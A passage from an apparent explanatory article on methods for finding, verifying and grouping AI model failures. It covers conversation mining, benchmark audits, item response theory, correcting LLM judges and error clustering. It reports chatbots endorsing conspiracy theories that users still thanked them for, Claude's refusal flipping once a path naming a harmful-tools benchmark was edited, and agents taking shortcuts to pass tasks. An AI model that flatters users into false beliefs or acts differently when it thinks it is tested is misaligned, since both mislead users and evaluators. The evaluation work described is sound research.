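Conversations with a worsening mood were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Sheahan gives only this ratio, not the rates behind it, but it is enough to estimate how many of the conversations with violations would be missed by reading only those with a worsening mood. If the mood worsens in a share *q* of all conversations, and violations are twice as common there as elsewhere, then the mood worsens in 2*q*/(1 + *q*) of the conversations with violations. If *q* is 10%, that is 18%. Someone who read only the conversations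 with a worsening mood would find violations twice as fast as someone who read only the others, but would miss more than four-fifths of the conversations with violations.

The signal can also be right by luck. In a case Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch", a user asked ChatGPT to polish a message begging someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge mistook the distress in the message for the user's own and flagged the conversation, in which ChatGPT may have helped with a fraud.

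OpenAI compared judges on a test set built from real conversations and from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. Problems were more common in this set than in ordinary use. Each judge scored the severity of every problem it detected from 0 to 7, and human experts provided reference scores. GPT-5 came closest to the experts, followed by o3 and then o1, two earlier OpenAI reasoning models. The order was the same for F1, which combines the share of flagged problems that were real with the share of real problems that the judge flagged. The better judges scored higher mainly because they missed fewer problems. Sheahan concludes that o1, then about a year old, was not capable enough for this work.

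The judges also detected known differences between ChatGPT's models, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone compared with GPT-4o. This is a reasonable check that the method detects something real, but it is little evidence of how often the judges are right when they report a new problem. OpenAI was also assessing its own product, with its own models, on conversations that outsiders can't see. Some of the replies in the judges' test set came from GPT-5, which was also the best-performing judge.

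### Users who stay satisfied

Searching for conversations in which users were unhappy will miss failures that users liked. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for replies that might distort a user's beliefs, or make moral judgements or personal decisions on the user's behalf. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these problems received a thumbs-up more often than average.

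Of two groups of about 50 cases each, a mood signal would probably find many cases in the first and few in the second. In the first group, users had sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted, and many soon told Claude they regretted it. In the second, users had come to believe conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most users in this group still believed the theories, and some thanked Claude.

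Sharma and colleagues could find the contented users because they had defined the behaviour in advance and had a model rate conversations for it. This method doesn't depend on complaints, but it only finds problems that somebody has already thought of. A developer who also wants to find unanticipated problems has to search user complaints as well.

Even people who read a whole conversation struggle to judge how well it went. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on a study of ChatGPT use, reports that agreement between human raters on the quality of interactions was only 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the user neither praises nor complains, the text may contain very little evidence of how well the conversation went.

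### From one report to a challenge set

Companies also receive direct reports of errors, one at a time. In *Angler*, Robertson, Wang and colleagues (2023) set out to help a machine translation team at Apple decide which errors to fix first. The team mostly worked from individual bug reports and random samples of requests. To learn how others handled the problem, the researchers interviewed 13 Apple practitioners who worked in different areas of machine learning, including image classification, forecasting and gesture recognition.

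Six of the 13 found possible failures through users or user testing. One showed an app to other people and discovered that its model tended to put any picture containing a hand into the same category. The standard test missed this because pictures with hands usually belonged to that category in both the training and test data.

After a report, the practitioners mostly took the same steps. They collected similar inputs into a challenge set and ran the model on it. If the model failed on many of them, the fault was systematic, and if it handled nearly all of them, the failure was probably a one-off. They then compared the challenge set with the training data to look for a cause, and considered how many users the fault affected and how badly. They usually fixed the fault by adding training data of the missing kind, though for an offensive output, a list of blocked words might be quicker.

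The hard part is knowing which inputs count as similar. In one failure, the length of a person's beard seemed to matter, but the labels recorded only whether there was a beard. A challenge set of bearded faces would have mixed the inputs that caused the failure with many that didn't, so a systematic error could have looked occasional.

Robertson and colleagues then built Angler, a tool that assembles challenge sets from usage logs without waiting for someone to report an error. This matters particularly for translation, because people who can't read the target language often can't tell that a translation is wrong. Angler builds some sets using simple rules, such as requiring any number in the source to reappear in the translation. It builds others from topics that users ask about but the training data barely covers.

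To find those topics, Angler places every sentence on a two-dimensional map on which sentences with similar meanings tend to lie close together. A logged sentence at point (*x*, *y*) gets a familiarity score

*FA*(*x*, *y*) = log[(1/*n*) Σ *K*(*x* − *x*ᵢ, *y* − *y*ᵢ)]

where (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) are the positions of the *n* training sentences and *K* is a bell-shaped function that is largest when two points coincide. A sentence with many training sentences nearby therefore scores high, and one in an empty region scores low. Angler takes 50,000 of the least familiar sentences, sorts them by topic and keeps the 100 largest topics.

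Seven people who work on translation at Apple tried the tool on an English–Spanish model. The researchers asked how they would divide a budget of 2,000 sentences among the challenge sets for professional translators to check. Most of the seven declined to give numbers, partly because they wanted to look inside the sets first. Reading the sentences changed their priorities. Some topics that had seemed important turned out to be mostly spam or automated messages. In the set of mismatched numbers, several people looked for plain errors, such as $1,100 becoming $100, which they could spot with little Spanish. Other mismatches were only differences in formatting.

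Robertson and colleagues did not test whether Angler's sets contain more errors than a random sample would. A model may translate an unfamiliar topic well, so a low familiarity score is only a reason to have someone check the translations.

### Long transcripts of agents

Language model agents use software tools over many steps, so they leave much longer records. The cause of a failure may lie dozens of steps before the final answer, or in the computer the agent was using. A benchmark of 100 tasks, with ten attempts at each, produces millions of tokens.

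*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that Transluce built for reading such transcripts. The user types a question, such as whether the agent ever did anything irrelevant to its task, and a language model checks every transcript for examples. Docent then groups the matches by what happened in each. Asking that question turned up ten cases in which GPT-4o got stuck and began to write gibberish, including a passage about "chestnut facts". Someone writing tests in advance would be unlikely to think of this failure.

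Docent also lets the user test an explanation. It saves snapshots of the agent's virtual machine during a run, so the user can return to an earlier step, change what the agent wrote or what a tool returned, and let the agent continue.

Meng and colleagues used Docent on InterCode, a benchmark in which an agent has to find a hidden string of text. GPT-4o made five attempts at each of 79 tasks and succeeded 68.6% of the time. The researchers had Docent group the reasons the agent got stuck. Many involved missing software, and a second grouping showed which programs the agent had tried to use. After the researchers installed 14 packages and turned on network access, the success rate rose to 78%, about 37 more successes in 395 attempts. In its short announcement, Transluce attributes the gain to the packages alone. But at least one task required a download, so some of the gain must have come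 from the network access.

GPT-4o still failed all five attempts at 11 tasks. Four of these were faulty, including one that asked who owned an internet address whose owner had since changed. The agent solved five of the other seven after hints or edits. In one, it had read the octal (base eight) numbers 063 and 070 as decimal, and it solved the task after a suggestion to consider other encodings. The agent could do the conversion but hadn't thought of it, and a score of zero doesn't distinguish that from being unable to do it.

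Editing a checkpoint and resuming the run can also show why a model behaved as it did. In AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, Claude tried to open a missing file and received an error message containing the path "benchmark/harmful_tools/". It then refused to plagiarise a short story. When researchers shortened the path to "tools/" and resumed the run, Claude no longer refused. One resumed run would be weak evidence, because the model might have chosen differently even without the edit, so a careful tester would resume several times with the edit and several times without it.

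Transcripts can also help explain why two models score differently. GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Transluce reports on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page that the newer model ran out of time on 49% of attempts, compared with 29% for the older one. Transluce attributes the drop to time-outs rather than performance, but a slower agent is still worse for a user with a deadline.

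Tools like Docent make many mistakes. Meng and colleagues say its summaries often contain false positives, and missing software is particularly hard to judge. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, had language models scan transcripts for four kinds of benchmark fault and compared the results with human grades. The scan for tool failures did worst, with an F1 of 0.27 for GPT-5.4 and 0.14 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Commands often fail during normal work, and some environments are incomplete on purpose. CORE-Bench, for example, leaves out Python packages because installing them is part of the task. Repairing it as Meng and colleagues repaired InterCode would raise the scores by removing part of the test.

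Simpler methods can narrow down what people have to read. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, suggest searching for standard error messages such as "command not found", and reading successful runs that are suspiciously short, since the agent may have found a shortcut. Searching for fixed phrases worked less well for refusals, because models refuse in many ways. When a language model scans the logs, they advise making it cite the relevant lines, since it may report things that aren't there.

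### Consent, privacy and who complains

Chatbot conversations can include private details about illnesses, debts and family quarrels, which seldom appear in transcripts of benchmark runs. Apple's translation logs came only from users who had opted in, and the researchers needed special permission to see them. Robertson and colleagues advise obtaining consent, removing identifying details before anyone reads the logs, and paying users where appropriate. Sharma and colleagues used Clio, which gives researchers summaries of groups of conversations instead of the conversations themselves.

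These protections limit what researchers can learn from the records and what they can publish. Sharma and colleagues could study only one conversation at a time, so they would miss a user who regretted Claude's advice a month later but didn't return to that conversation to say so. Robertson and colleagues couldn't publish the translation model or logs they used, so they demonstrated Angler on public data instead. To turn private failures into a public challenge dataset, researchers have to rewrite the inputs and then check that the new versions still make the model fail, because rewriting may remove the trigger.

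Users who consent or give feedback may also differ from other users. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share of Claude feedback conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting users' beliefs or decisions appeared to rise. Sharma and colleagues can't say whether the model had changed, users had come to trust it more, or different people had started giving feedback. Complaint counts have the same weakness. Users may file hundreds of reports about an irritating habit they notice at once, but none about a mistranslated dose in a language they don't know.

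## Telling model errors from faulty questions, faulty grading and chance

Some of the failures that people and search programs report are not model errors. When crowdworkers wrote items for Adversarial NLI, for example, verifiers confirmed only about half of the apparent errors in the later rounds. Anyone looking for a pattern in a set of failures needs to remove these false alarms first.

The usual answer to "How many days is it from 28 February to 2 March 2024?" is three. If the question's author counted both the first and the last day, the answer in the key will be four, and a model that answers "three" will be marked wrong. A person can catch this by solving the question without looking at the key and checking whether it has a second reading. Even with the right key, a grading program that accepts only "3" will reject "three days", so someone also has to compare the model's answer with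 the key. Finally, a model that gets the question right 19 times out of 20 may happen to fail on the one attempt that is graded, which a person can check by asking it the question several more times.

### Why strong models need more checking

Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 1,000 items are so faulty that every model's answer is marked wrong. A weak model that errs on 30% of the 980 sound items makes 294 real errors. The faulty items bring its total to 314, so they account for about 6% of its apparent errors. A strong model that errs on 1% of the sound items makes about 10 real errors, so the same 20 faulty items account for about 67% of its total.

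If a share *f* of the items is faulty and a model errs on a share *e* of the sound ones, faulty items account for *f*/(*f* + (1 − *f*)*e*) of its apparent errors. This fraction approaches 1 as *e* approaches zero, so testers have to check a larger share of the apparent errors when the model is better.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) measured this fraction on samples from older benchmarks that leading models had nearly mastered. They gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question on which at least one model was marked wrong. They corrected wrong reference answers and deleted questions that were ambiguous or impossible, such as a problem that starts with ten cattle stalls and later mentions twenty. They call the cleaned sets "platinum" benchmarks, meaning that a perfect model could score 100%.

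Of 300 questions in SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, 30 were faulty. Models among the best available in January 2025 averaged 18.8 errors before the set was cleaned and 4.3 after, so faults in the test caused 77% of the apparent errors. Such faults caused 48% of the apparent errors in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They caused only 10% in a set of questions about what a pronoun refers to, because 5 of its 200 questions were faulty and the models made many real mistakes.

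Cleaning SVAMP dealt with 30 faulty questions but removed only about 14 errors per model, so the average model must have given the expected answer to about half of the faulty questions. Perhaps it read the ambiguous ones as intended. If the same were true of the benchmark of 1,000 items, faults in the test would cause about half of the strong model's apparent errors instead of two-thirds.

The errors that remained after cleaning were real, and some were surprisingly basic. One sentence described someone who stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models wrongly identified "it" as the pen. A developer who dismissed the last few errors on an old benchmark as noise would have missed this mistake.

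### How response patterns expose faulty items

People can reread a few hundred questions, but MMLU has about 14,000. A table of which models got which items right can help them decide where to start. Stronger models should do better than weaker ones on a sound item. If the weak models get an item right and the strong ones get it wrong, the item may be faulty.

Item response theory, a set of statistical methods for analysing exams, makes this idea precise. Truong uses its simplest version, the Rasch model:

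*P*(*X*ᵢⱼ = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − *z*ⱼ))

Here *X*ᵢⱼ is 1 if language model *i* gets item *j* right, θᵢ is the model's ability and *z*ⱼ is the item's difficulty. The chance of a right answer is 50% if ability equals difficulty, 88% if ability is 2 units higher and 12% if it is 2 units lower.

The formula depends on some strong assumptions. A model's total score has to capture everything its answers reveal about its ability, which implies that the whole benchmark measures a single ability. Results on different items must also be independent once that ability is fixed. If all this holds, no two items can be negatively correlated across models. Truong uses three statistics to find items that break this rule:

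- The item-total correlation compares results on one item with the models' total scores.
- The average tetrachoric correlation compares the item with every other item. It treats each answer as the result of a hidden quantity that either passes a threshold or doesn't, and estimates how closely the hidden quantities for two items move together.
- The scalability coefficient adds up the item's covariances with all the other items and divides the sum by the amount of variation expected from chance.

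A low or negative value of any of these makes an item suspect. Suppose five models have total scores of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. An item's item-total correlation is 0.87 if only the top three models get it right and −0.87 if only the bottom three do. In the second case, a person should read the item.

Truong first tried the statistics on 997 GSM8K questions, 88 of which were invalid according to the platinum annotations. All three statistics found faulty questions faster than two simpler methods, but each missed some that the others found. Experts then reviewed the 50 questions with the most suspicious tetrachoric correlations in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark with the best result, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real flaws. This percentage is the precision of the flags and doesn't measure how many faulty questions were never flagged.

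One of the flawed items came from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. To test whether a model would write a negative stereotype, it asked in heavy slang for a scheming character who was a "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur". "Bird" meant a woman, but models that misunderstood and wrote about actual birds got better marks. Faulty items can also greatly change a model's rank. DeepSeek-R1 was third from the bottom on GSM8K before the revision and second from the top after it.

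The method needs results from many different models, because models with similar training make similar mistakes. Truong recommends 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

A language model can do the first round of reviewing. Truong gave OpenAI's o1 the first 100 GSM8K questions, each with its answer key and several models' responses, and asked it to classify each question as valid or invalid and explain why. Human experts found about 30 of the questions invalid, and Truong reports that o1 identified the invalid questions with 98% precision. That may mean that 98 of its 100 verdicts were right, since a single mistake among 30 flags would lower precision to 97%. The task was fairly easy because about 28 of the 30 faults were grading problems, which a reviewer can spot by comparing a response with the key. A model that can't solve the questions would be much less useful for finding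 wrong keys.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a more flexible formula:

*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e^−*a*(θ − *b*))

The parameter *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. A very weak model succeeds with probability *c* and a very strong one with probability *d*. A sound item should have a *d* close to 1. For each item, Land and Bikel fit one curve with *d* fixed at 1 and a second with *d* fixed at 0, in which success becomes less likely as ability rises. They flag the item if the second curve explains the results better.

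Applying this to 114 models and seven benchmarks flagged 874 of 20,986 items. Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those with no single best answer, 95% had a wrong label.

People couldn't review about 20,000 items, so these verdicts came from GPT-5.4, which weighed the arguments of several other strong models. The method flags items where strong models disagree with the label, so using a strong model to confirm the flags is partly circular. Land and Bikel acknowledge this and found that leaving GPT-5.4's own answers out of the data hardly changed the order of the flags, but GPT-5.4 may still share blind spots with the other strong models.

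### When a flagged item is sound

Sometimes the strong models really are wrong. If weak models guess almost at random and strong ones settle on the same tempting wrong answer, the results look the same as when the label is wrong. Land and Bikel say that response data can't distinguish the two cases, so a flag should only send an item for review. The Inverse Scaling Prize was set up to collect items of this kind, on which larger models do worse. A developer who deleted every one of those items that the statistics flagged would lose the most interesting ones.

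Vendrow and colleagues found a weakness that could easily be lost this way. When asked which of two events happened second, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two other models answered with the first event more than 85% of the time, while many other models had no trouble. If most of the models that fail such a question do well on the rest of the benchmark, the question's item-total correlation could turn negative even though the question and answer key are correct.

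A sound item can also stand out because it tests a different skill from the rest of the benchmark. Truong shows that items can be negatively correlated if they depend on different abilities. For example, a knowledge test might include a few unanswerable questions to see whether models admit that they don't know. If the models that know most also tend to guess most, those questions will look faulty, although they may be the only ones that reveal the guessing.

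Reviewers should therefore delete an item only when they can name the fault, such as a wrong calculation in the answer key, a missing diagram or a second reasonable reading. They should also record their reasons, because reviewers make mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues checked 100 questions that an earlier team had also checked, and the two teams disagreed about one, where an expert on the earlier team had changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

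### What recent audits found

Audits in 2026 found serious faults in benchmarks that developers had relied on to compare the best models. The percentages of faulty items are hard to compare across audits because the auditors used different methods to choose which items to examine.

| Benchmark | Items in the set | What the auditors examined | Faulty items | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
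| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently | 82 | at least 16% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (public part) | 731 | 286 tasks that an automated filter flagged | 200 or 249 | 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath | 350 | the whole set, with help from AI | 147 | 42% |

In both SWE-bench datasets, a model has to change the code of a real software project, and hidden tests check the result. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks had serious flaws. That percentage doesn't apply to all 500 tasks, because the auditors had picked troublesome ones. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, the tests for one task required a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the instructions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for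 features the instructions didn't mention.

Three software engineers reviewed each of the 500 tasks when OpenAI assembled the dataset in 2024, but they missed these flaws. If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so a developer trying to raise it might have had almost no real model errors left to fix.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026, then withdrew the recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, while a panel of engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. Both groups reviewed only the 286 tasks that a filter had flagged, so the other 445 may include more broken tasks.

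Other broken tasks had tests that checked too little, so a model could pass with an incomplete solution. The engineers found this to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. Anyone who reviews only failures will miss these tasks, so a sample of passes needs checking too.

FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and checked. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, from the research institute Epoch AI, reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI released a new version in June, after human reviewers had gone through the results. The changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones. Benchmarks written by experts can evidently still contain errors, and few people can check the answer to a problem that takes a specialist hours or days to solve.

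A model that does well on faulty items should also be checked. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the instructions did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Land and Bikel found that one model trained to score answers, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the labels they had flagged as wrong, while similar models agreed with 38%. The model may have seen the labels in training, but Land and Bikel can't rule out other explanations.

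### Checking the judge

When answers are too varied to compare with a key, testers often use a language model as the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge's accuracy with two numbers. Its sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity, *q*₀, is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the target model's true accuracy is θ, the judge will on average report an accuracy of

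*p* = (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)θ + (1 − *q*₀)

Suppose *q*₁ is 0.9, *q*₀ is 0.7, and the target model gets 950 of 1,000 questions right. The judge wrongly rejects 95 of the 950 right answers and correctly rejects 35 of the 50 wrong ones. It therefore reports 130 failures, 73% of which are its own mistakes. As with faulty items, most reported failures are false alarms when real errors are rare, even if the judge is fairly accurate.

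Simple agreement with human graders hides this problem. The judge in this example agrees with people on 89% of answers, but a judge that accepted everything would agree on 95% and find no failures. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement and equals (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement). Here chance agreement is 83.3%, so kappa is only 0.34. A tester should also report both error rates, because kappa doesn't show whether the judge is too strict or too lenient.

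Rearranging the formula for *p* gives a corrected estimate of the target model's accuracy:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

In the example, (0.87 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 gives back the true 0.95. In practice, the tester has to estimate *q*₀ and *q*₁ from a sample of answers that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. With *m*₀ wrong answers and *m*₁ correct answers in that sample, and *n* answers in the test, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

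[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

With 100 labelled answers of each kind, the 95% margin of error in the example is about 10 percentage points, so the model's real failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 15%. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the last term in the brackets, so it helps to label more of the correct answers. Labelling about 160 correct and 40 wrong answers instead reduces the margin to about 8 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

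It may be better not to use a judge. Lee and colleagues compared a corrected judge with having people grade a random sample of the target model's answers, using the same number of human labels for both. Their formula implies that a judge equally good at accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones must be right about 85% of the time to be worth using for a model with 50% accuracy, and about 96% of the time for a model with 95% accuracy. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers, was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

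A tester who does use a judge can validate it as follows.

1. Draw a random sample from all the target model's answers, including those the judge accepted. A sample of rejected answers alone would show how many of the rejections were mistakes, but not how many failures the judge missed.
2. Have at least two people grade each answer without seeing the judge's verdict, and settle their disagreements by a rule fixed in advance.
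3. Calculate the agreement, kappa and both error rates, then correct the score and report its margin of error.
4. Repeat the check for each new target model, and whenever the judge's instructions or the type of question changes.

The last step matters because a judge may grade one model's answers more accurately than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies such differences as the main risk of using the same labelled sample for several models, and warns that corrections based on small samples can be unstable.

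This method corrects the total but can't show which 95 of the 130 reported failures were false, so a person still has to read each reported failure before it goes into a challenge dataset.

### Running the same item again

Because a model's answers can vary from run to run, a search that tries each input only once will collect many unlucky failures.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of failing on each of 990 items and an 80% chance on each of another ten. A single pass through all 1,000 will produce about 28 failures, about 20 of them on the 990 items that the model nearly always gets right. If the tester reruns the 28 failed items five times each and keeps those that fail at least three times, almost none of the 20 will remain, while each of the other eight or so has a 94% chance of staying. The original failure shouldn't count toward the three, because the tester selected the item for that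 failure.

Each new run should start in a fresh conversation, with the settings that users get. Many models have a temperature setting that controls how randomly they choose words. Lowering it to zero makes the answers more repeatable, but it may hide a failure that users see regularly or make a rare one look consistent. If a language model grades the answers, its grades can vary too. The tester can check this by having it grade the same answer several times.

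Five clean runs don't prove that a failure was a fluke, because a model that fails 20% of the time will pass all five about a third of the time. More runs detect rarer failures, but they also make it easier to call an item unreliable. OpenAI ran o3 on each SWE-bench Verified task 64 times to find the tasks the model couldn't solve consistently. With that many runs, a model that fails 1% of the time has a 47% chance of failing at least once. Recording the number of failures out of the number of runs is therefore more useful than labeling an item "passed" or "failed". Murray and colleagues reported their repeat tests of SURF's findings in this way.

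Repeated runs don't help if there are too few items. If a model is 90% accurate overall, its score on a slice of 25 items has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/25), or 6 percentage points. A score of 80% could therefore easily be due to chance, and someone who compares dozens of slices will probably find a few that score this low by chance alone. The remedy is to write more items of the same kind and test the model on those.

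## Grouping individual errors into failure modes

After a tester removes the false alarms, hundreds of real errors may remain. Fixing them one at a time would take too long and wouldn't help with untested inputs. The tester needs a claim of the form "the model fails when X", which also covers those inputs.

Researchers usually identify failure modes by reading some errors and sorting them by apparent cause. In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) surveyed ten papers that had done this. The samples ranged from 50 to 200 errors and often covered less than 5% of the model's errors. Such samples also leave out the inputs the model handled correctly. If 30 of 50 errors involve long questions, the model may do worse on long questions, or 60% of all the questions may be long.

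Wu and colleagues built a tool for grouping errors more carefully. The tester writes a definition that a program can apply, such as "more than 20 words" instead of "long". The program applies it to the whole dataset and collects every input that fits, including those the model handled correctly. The tester then edits the inputs to see whether removing the suspected cause also removes the error.

### Checking a suspected cause

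Wu and colleagues demonstrated this on BiDAF, one of the reading-comprehension models that crowdworkers tried to fool in *Beat the AI*. One question asked who created the 2005 theme for Doctor Who. The passage said that John Debney had arranged the theme in 1996 and Murray Gold in 2005, and BiDAF answered "John Debney". Four of the ten experts in Wu and colleagues' user study suspected a general pattern, in which BiDAF picks a wrong answer of the right type from elsewhere in the passage.

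To count such cases, Wu and colleagues selected items that met four conditions:

- The right answer is a named entity, such as a person, a date or a number.
- The passage contains other entities of that type.
- BiDAF's answer is also of that type.
- BiDAF's answer has no words in common with the right one.

This gave 192 items, or 5.7% of BiDAF's errors. The last condition selects only errors, so the count isn't evidence that rivals make errors more likely. Without the last two conditions, the group includes every item with a rival, and BiDAF answered 79% of these exactly right, compared with 80% of all items with entity answers and 68% of the whole dataset. The 80% includes the items with rivals, so the gap between items with and without rivals is wider than one point. It would be five points if four-fifths of the items with entity answers had a rival. Even so, a rival in the passage is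 a poor predictor of failure.

Wu and colleagues also report that BiDAF was 88% accurate when its answer had the right type. This figure is less informative than it seems because a correct answer always has the right type, so this condition excludes only wrong answers.

They then replaced each wrongly chosen rival with the symbol "#" and ran BiDAF again. It gave the right answer in 48% of the 192 items. In 29% it chose another wrong answer, almost always another rival, and in 23% it chose the "#" itself. Rivals therefore seem to cause many of these errors, so a developer could reasonably work on the problem. But BiDAF usually answers correctly even when a rival is present, so a user would gain very little by avoiding every passage with two names in it.

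The study also tested whether readers can reproduce a published error analysis. The paper that introduced BiDAF sorted 50 of the model's errors by hand. One category was imprecise answer boundaries, where the model finds the right place but selects too many or too few words. Wu and colleagues asked the ten experts to define this category so that it could be applied to the whole dataset. The resulting groups contained between 13.8% and 45.2% of all BiDAF's errors. One expert allowed up to two extra or missing words at each end, which gave 22.1%, while another required an F1 above 0.7, which gave 13.8%. The experts rated how closely their groups matched the published description at 4.8 out of 5 on average, so they did not realize that they disagreed. When a paper reports only that some share of errors had imprecise boundaries, readers may picture very different sets of errors.

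### Letting a program find the groups

A precise definition helps only a tester who already suspects something. Many programs look for groups automatically, usually in four steps.

1. A model turns each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar items.
2. A clustering program collects items whose embeddings are close together.
3. The program compares each cluster's error rate with the overall rate.
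4. A person or a language model describes in words what the items in a cluster have in common.

*SEAL* (Rajani, Liang and colleagues, 2022) is an early example for text, and analyses models that label reviews as positive or negative. It takes the 1% or 2% of reviews with the highest loss, which are those where the model gave the labelled answer the lowest probability. It clusters these reviews using the model's internal representations, and GPT-3 then names each cluster. Rajani and colleagues measured the model's accuracy on every test review that matched a cluster's name.

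| Group | Reviews | Accuracy in the group | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clubs (Yelp) | 574 | 90% | 95% |
| Waterfront businesses (Yelp) | 11 | 72% | 95% |
| Bath products (Amazon) | 78 | 79% | 89% |
| SD cards (Amazon) | 13 | 61% | 89% |
| Films starring "Bill" (IMDB) | 644 | 79% | 86% |
| Foreign films (IMDB) | 262 | 80% | 86% |

These names describe what the reviews are about, as the prompt to GPT-3 required, but they don't explain why a sentiment model would struggle with reviews that mention SD cards or someone called Bill. When a cluster had more than about 25 reviews, GPT-3 tended to give only general names such as "customer reviews of products", so Rajani and colleagues split large clusters until they were below that size.

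In a worked example, the user reads the reviews and notices that some of the model's worst errors on Yelp are on reviews by customers who expected a bad experience and had a good one. The model apparently gives too much weight to the negative expectation. Such reviews could be about a dentist, a club or a frozen custard stand, so a search by type of business would not group them together.

Some clusters reflected labelling errors rather than model errors. Their names, such as "terrible food", expressed the opposite sentiment to the reviews' labels, and on inspection many of the labels were wrong and the model was right. A tester should therefore recheck the labels after grouping, because a cluster can reveal a labelling error that was easy to miss in a single item.

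*iSEA* (Yuan, Vig and Rajani, 2022) avoids the problem of naming clusters by defining groups with words from the start. A group might be every item that contains "delicious", or every short item that contains it. *iSEA* first trains a simple classifier to predict which items the model gets wrong, and uses it to shortlist words that might be linked to errors, usually fewer than 500. It then reports the words and pairs of words whose groups have an above-average error rate and make up at least 5% of the data. Anyone can tell which items belong to such a group, but the word may have nothing to do with the cause of the errors.

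In their example, a developer trains a natural language inference model on government documents, where it is 80% accurate, and tests it on travel writing, where accuracy falls to 72%. "Island" heads the list of words linked to errors, and only 15 training examples contain it. The word leads the developer to a useful set of errors, but they don't form a single failure mode. They seem to have several causes rather than a shared lack of training text about islands. In one, the model fails to connect a botanical estate with flowers, and in another it doesn't recognise that the Greek island of Milos isn't in Africa. A third requires it to connect a financial centre with banks, although "financial" appears more than 1,000 times in the training data.

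### Grouping by how the model fails

ProbeLLM also tries to group the failures it finds according to their mechanism. Huang and colleagues argue that embeddings of the questions alone can't do this, because they tend to sort failures by subject. A leap-year error about travel dates would end up far from a leap-year error about loan interest.

To address this, GPT-5.2 compares the wrong answer with the reference and describes the error. The program then embeds the question and the description together, written *z*(*x*) = emb(*x* ∥ error(*x*)), where ∥ denotes concatenation. If the descriptions of both leap-year failures mention that the model gave February 28 days, their embeddings should move closer together. The question's subject can still influence the grouping, because the question is part of the embedded text.

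The clustering program, HDBSCAN, groups failures that lie in dense regions and leaves isolated ones ungrouped. A language model then describes each cluster using a few failures from its centre, typically three, and several from its edge, each paired with the most similar question that the target model answered correctly.

These near-miss successes keep the description from becoming too broad. Suppose every failure in a cluster is a question about the number of days between two dates in a leap year. A language model given only the failures might report that the target model can't count days. If the nearest success is the same question about 2023, the comparison suggests that leap years are the problem. The method depends on finding such close pairs and on GPT-5.2's diagnosis of each error being accurate. When the target model's whole reply is "two", that diagnosis can only be a guess.

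### Starting from a written diagnosis

If a language model can describe each error, a program can group the descriptions. In *CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025), a judge scores each answer and writes a short critique of it. A language model then summarises the critiques of the imperfect answers, lists the recurring issues, merges duplicates, and matches each critique to one or more issues.

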